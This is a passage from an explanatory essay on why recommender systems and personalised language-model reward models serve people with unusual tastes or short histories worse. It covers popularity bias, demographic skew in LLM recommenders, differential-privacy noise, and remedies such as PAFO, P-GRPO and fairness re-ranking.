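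A personalised model can predict a customer's choices better if it works out which group she belongs to, but this takes more evidence for an unusual customer. Say 10% of customers are poetry readers, who buy poetry on 80% of their visits, while everyone else buys it on 20%. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a customer is a poetry reader if she buys poetry on each of her first few visits.

| Poetry purchases in the log | Probability that she is a poetry reader |
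|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 88% |

Someone who likes bestsellers gets suitable recommendations from her first visit, because the model assumes new customers are like most others. A poetry reader has to buy two poetry books before the model's best guess about her is right. If she buys one on her phone and the other on her laptop without logging in, the shop has two records, each with a 31% probability of belonging to a poetry reader, and the model treats both as belonging to bestseller readers. This is still the best guess from the evidence in each record, because any other would be wrong more often on average.

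People with short records get worse recommendations in practice. *Fairness-aware Differentially Private Collaborative Filtering* (Yang, Ge and colleagues, 2023) used product reviews from Amazon and clicks from the online marketplace Etsy. In all four product categories, the less active 80% of users got worse recommendations than the most active 20%. For home goods on Etsy, matrix factorisation had a ranking score of 10.7 out of 100 for the less active users and 15.2 for the most active. Part of the gap may come from the test, because active users also had more clicks held back for testing, which gave a recommendation more chances to match.

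### Falling back on popular items

When a model has little evidence about someone, it often recommends what is popular. Abdollahpouri (2020), in *Multi-sided Exposure Bias in Recommendation*, sorted film viewers and music listeners into three equal groups by the share of their history made up of the most popular items. These items were a small part of the catalogue but had received about 20% of all ratings. One common method, which recommends items similar to those a person already likes, took almost 100% of its recommendations from these popular items, even for the group least interested in them. It recommended none of the least popular items, which together had also received about 20% of the ratings.

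Matrix factorisation did not favour popular items in the same way, so the problem depends partly on the choice of model. Abdollahpouri also measured whether recommended items were about as popular as the items people had chosen before. This is different from accuracy. On the music data, matrix factorisation matched the popularity of people's past choices much better than a list of bestsellers did, but its recommendations were correct about as often. Recommending obscure albums at random could also improve the match, even though the albums would suit hardly anyone.

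Language models have default preferences that can favour some groups of users over others. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) had three models repeatedly pick ten posts out of 100. The posts came from a pool of 10,000 by 1,000 Twitter users who had reported their age, politics and other characteristics in a survey. The researchers compared who wrote the chosen posts with who wrote the rest. When the models had only the text of the posts, they over-represented users aged 65 and over by 3.5 percentage points and under-represented those aged 25 to 34 by 2.7. They over-represented left-leaning users by 3.8 points and right-leaning users by 2.6, and under-represented centrists by 4.9. All three models under-represented Black users, by between 1.6 and 2.7 points.

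Much of this is probably because the models strongly favoured posts about news and social concerns, which made up 48.7% of posts by the oldest authors and 15.3% of posts by authors aged 18 to 24. When Pagan and colleagues adjusted for topic, length, tone and similar features, the demographic differences typically shrank by about a third, though most remained.

The study describes whose posts the models chose when they had no reader's history, so the results can't show which readers a personalised version would serve worst. However, a model may default to the same choices for a new user, and someone who prefers jokes and conversation to political news would then have to provide more evidence before her feed suited her.

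### Minority preferences in language models

Providers can personalise a chat assistant with a reward model, which scores possible answers to predict which one a particular user would prefer. Zhao, Ni and colleagues tested three kinds of personalised reward model on two populations of simulated users in *PAFO* (June 2026). The first population had 100 users, and they defined the minority as the 15 whose choices the other users agreed with least. In the second, each of 500 users preferred one of five writing styles. The majority preferred an academic style (60%) or a business style (25%), and 5% preferred each of the other three styles, including a literary one.

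The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which of two answers a user preferred. GPO and VPL infer a summary of a user's tastes from examples, while P-RLHF learns a separate vector for each user.

| Reward model | First population, minority | First population, majority | Second population, minority | Second population, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not personalised | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
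| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |

Several of the minority scores are far below the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests that the models were applying the majority's taste to everyone. In the second population, a model that always ranked the two common styles above the three rare ones, and otherwise guessed, would predict 25% of the minority's choices correctly. GPO and VPL did little better, at 31% to 34%, despite having information about each user. In the first population, both did worse for the minority than the model with no personalisation. P-RLHF did much better, but still had gaps of 19 and 9 points.

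Zhao and colleagues attribute the gaps to training that minimises total error across all comparisons, most of which come from people with common tastes.

The researchers made both populations unbalanced on purpose, and every user in the second was a pure example of one style. Real people's tastes overlap more, so the gaps could be much smaller for them. The earlier tests with PersonaMem-v2 also used invented users, but their results are consistent with these gaps, since models did worst on preferences that went against a stereotype.

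### Collecting less data

Limiting data collection can affect these users more than others. Leysen and colleagues suspected that unusual or varied tastes take more data to describe. If so, a limit of, say, 15 purchases per customer would reduce accuracy more for the poetry readers than for the bestseller readers. European data protection law requires companies to limit data to what is necessary, but it also requires the data to be adequate for their purpose. Shanmugam and colleagues point out that adequacy may sometimes require collecting more data about groups that a dataset under-represents.

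When Shanmugam and colleagues had a service choose which ratings to request, the few users who supplied much of the data also tended to get better predictions. Some people would probably agree to share more data in return for better predictions, but the service would have to ask them.

Providers can also protect people by adding random noise. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record barely changes what a system is likely to produce. The system meets it if, for any two datasets that differ by one record and any set of possible results,

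P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ.

In differential privacy, a smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. With ε = 1, one record can multiply the probability of a result by at most about 2.7, apart from that allowance. Developers commonly limit how much each record can change the model during training, then add noise to every update. A pattern shared by thousands of people will still stand out from the noise, but one shared by only ten may not.

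Yang and colleagues measured the effect on active and less active users. The table gives ranking scores for home goods with matrix factorisation. The last row shows the scores with the addition of a remedy they designed.

| Training | Most active fifth | Everyone else | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 15.17 | 10.73 | 4.44 |
| Noise, with ε = 1 | 14.44 | 9.15 | 5.29 |
| Noise and the researchers' remedy | 13.55 | 9.87 | 3.68 |

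Noise lowered the score by about 5% for active users and about 15% for everyone else. Yang and colleagues report that noise widened the gap by 15% to 20% across the four product categories. The separate groups' scores suggest that the effect depends on the model, since they imply that the gap grew by 19% to 23% with matrix factorisation but only 5% to 10% with a neural network.

*Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems* (Parsarad and Wagner, 2025) also found large differences between models. A neural recommender lost less than 10% of its accuracy at ε of about 1 when noise was added during training. Two simpler models lost more, especially for people with niche tastes, and a fourth model became much less accurate for groups with little data. A provider could therefore offer the same privacy guarantee with two different models, one of which would leave niche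 users much worse off.

Another approach is to add noise only where it is most needed. Nearest-neighbour recommenders repeatedly use some people's histories to serve others, but rarely use most people's. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes ReuseKNN, which relies on a smaller set of neighbours and adds noise only to the data of those it uses heavily. This preserves more accuracy overall, but a poetry reader would still get noisy recommendations if her few neighbours were among those whose data it protects.

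### Measuring a gap may require sensitive data

A service can't check whether its model serves older women worse than younger men unless it has their ages and genders. Many people would rather not share these, and collecting them creates a new privacy risk. Those who refuse also drop out of the results. Rampisela and colleagues, for example, had to exclude users in the film data who hadn't reported their gender, age or occupation.

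A provider could infer these characteristics instead. Parsarad and Wagner cite research showing that records of what people watch or buy can reveal age, gender, occupation and political orientation. But the provider would hold sensitive information that people had chosen not to give. Its guesses would also tend to be wrong for people whose tastes are unusual for their age or gender, who may also be the people the recommender serves worst.

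Ignoring demographics does not remove the differences. In the study by Pagan and colleagues, the differences appeared even when the models had only the authors' writing. Adding nine verified characteristics to a version that already included likes and follower counts changed the models' choices only slightly.

Without collecting sensitive data, a provider can measure how evenly accuracy is spread across individuals, or use its own log to compare people by activity or taste. Rampisela and colleagues found that, in all three datasets, the model with the lowest Gini coefficient between individuals also had the lowest between demographic groups. But when they ranked all the models they had tested, no individual measure consistently agreed with the group measures closely enough to replace them. A provider could instead ask a sample of volunteers for their age and gender and use the answers only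 for testing. This would expose fewer people's data, but volunteers may differ from other users.

### What the remedies gain and cost

The simplest remedy, reweighting, counts each training example from the minority more than once. Zhao and colleagues tried weights of 1.1 to 1.3. They also developed a method of their own, PAFO, which aims for a Pareto improvement, meaning that at least one group does better and none does worse. It has three steps:

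1. Train a personalised reward model on everybody's comparisons. This model mostly learns the majority's tastes.
2. Make copies and train each one further on a single minority group, to produce specialists.
3. Train one final model on everybody's comparisons again, while also teaching it to match the probabilities given by the specialist for each user's group. The majority's specialist is the model from step 1.

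The provider needs to know each user's group only during training. The table compares these methods with P-RLHF, the model they build on, and with the minority specialists alone.

| Reward model | First population, minority | First population, majority | Second population, minority | Second population, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| With reweighting | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
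| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |
| Minority specialists | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |

Reweighting improved accuracy for both groups in the first population. In the second, it raised accuracy by three points for the minority but lowered it by two for the majority, which reduced overall accuracy because the majority is much larger. PAFO improved on P-RLHF for both groups in both populations. Its lead over reweighting is less certain in the first population, where the minority's score is based on only 300 comparisons and the two methods' scores differ by five comparisons.

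The specialists' results show that the minority's data contained enough information for much better predictions. PAFO achieved only about a third of the possible improvement, partly because a model that serves everyone has to infer whether a user belongs to the minority, while a specialist does not.

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, changed how a language model learns from rewards. In a widely used training method, the model writes several answers, and training encourages those with above-average rewards. The researchers, who work at Apple, argue that this favours people who are easy to please. Suppose answers earn 0.8 on average from the majority and 0.3 from a minority, and the average for a mixed batch is 0.7. An answer that earns 0.4 from a minority user is better than she usually gets, but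 training discourages it because it is below 0.7. Their method, P-GRPO, instead compares each reward with past rewards from the same group of users:

advantage = (reward − group's past average) / group's past standard deviation.

If the minority's standard deviation is 0.1, this answer has an advantage of +1, so training encourages it.

Wang and colleagues used MovieLens data to test how well a model could pick, from a short list, the next film a person would watch. They grouped users with similar profiles and measured the gap in accuracy between the best-predicted and worst-predicted groups.

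| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst groups |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Separate averages for each group, within a batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| VPL | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

VPL and P-GRPO had nearly the same average accuracy, but the gap was twice as large with VPL. P-GRPO clearly improved the average but narrowed the gap by only about a point, which could be chance. P-GRPO's benefit also depends on grouping people sensibly, and it disappeared when Wang and colleagues assigned people to groups at random.

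Yang and colleagues apply their remedy after training. The model lists 20 items for each user, and an optimiser then picks ten of them, keeping the predicted scores as high as possible while holding the accuracy gap below a limit. For home goods with strong privacy, this raised the less active users' score by about 8% and lowered the active users' by about 6%. The overall score rose from 10.21 to 10.61 because the less active group is four times as large. The remedy also adds noise more efficiently, so the re-ranking may not account for all of the improvement.

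### Equal accuracy and equal benefit

A provider can always close an accuracy gap by making its model less accurate for the users it infers best. If the bookshop's model were right 55% of the time for everybody, the gap would be zero, but 90 customers would be worse off and the ten poetry readers would gain nothing.

*Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a common fairness test in which researchers change the gender or age in a prompt and measure how much the recommendations change. The paper points out that a different list isn't always unfair, because it may reflect different preferences. Newer tests measure whether the change makes the recommendations less useful to some groups, but they require an accurate estimate of what each user wants. That estimate is likely to be poor for people whose preferences are hard to infer, so these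 tests are least reliable for the users they are meant to protect.

Even a correctly measured accuracy score doesn't show how much harm each mistake does. An assistant might miss one preference in ten for each of two users, but the missed preference could be a dislike of emojis for one and a food allergy for the other. Mistakes also matter more to people with few alternatives. A reader of Norwegian poetry who gets a bad recommendation may have nowhere else to look, while a reader of bestsellers can find another in any bookshop.

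Some of the people whose behaviour is easiest to predict may also benefit least. The video feed's predictions about Joan were almost perfect on the night of the eleven clips about back pain. To compare benefits between groups, a provider would have to ask people in each group whether the service had been good for them, and small groups would provide few answers. At Kuaishou's response rate, a group that accounts for 1% of views would provide fewer than one answer per million total views.
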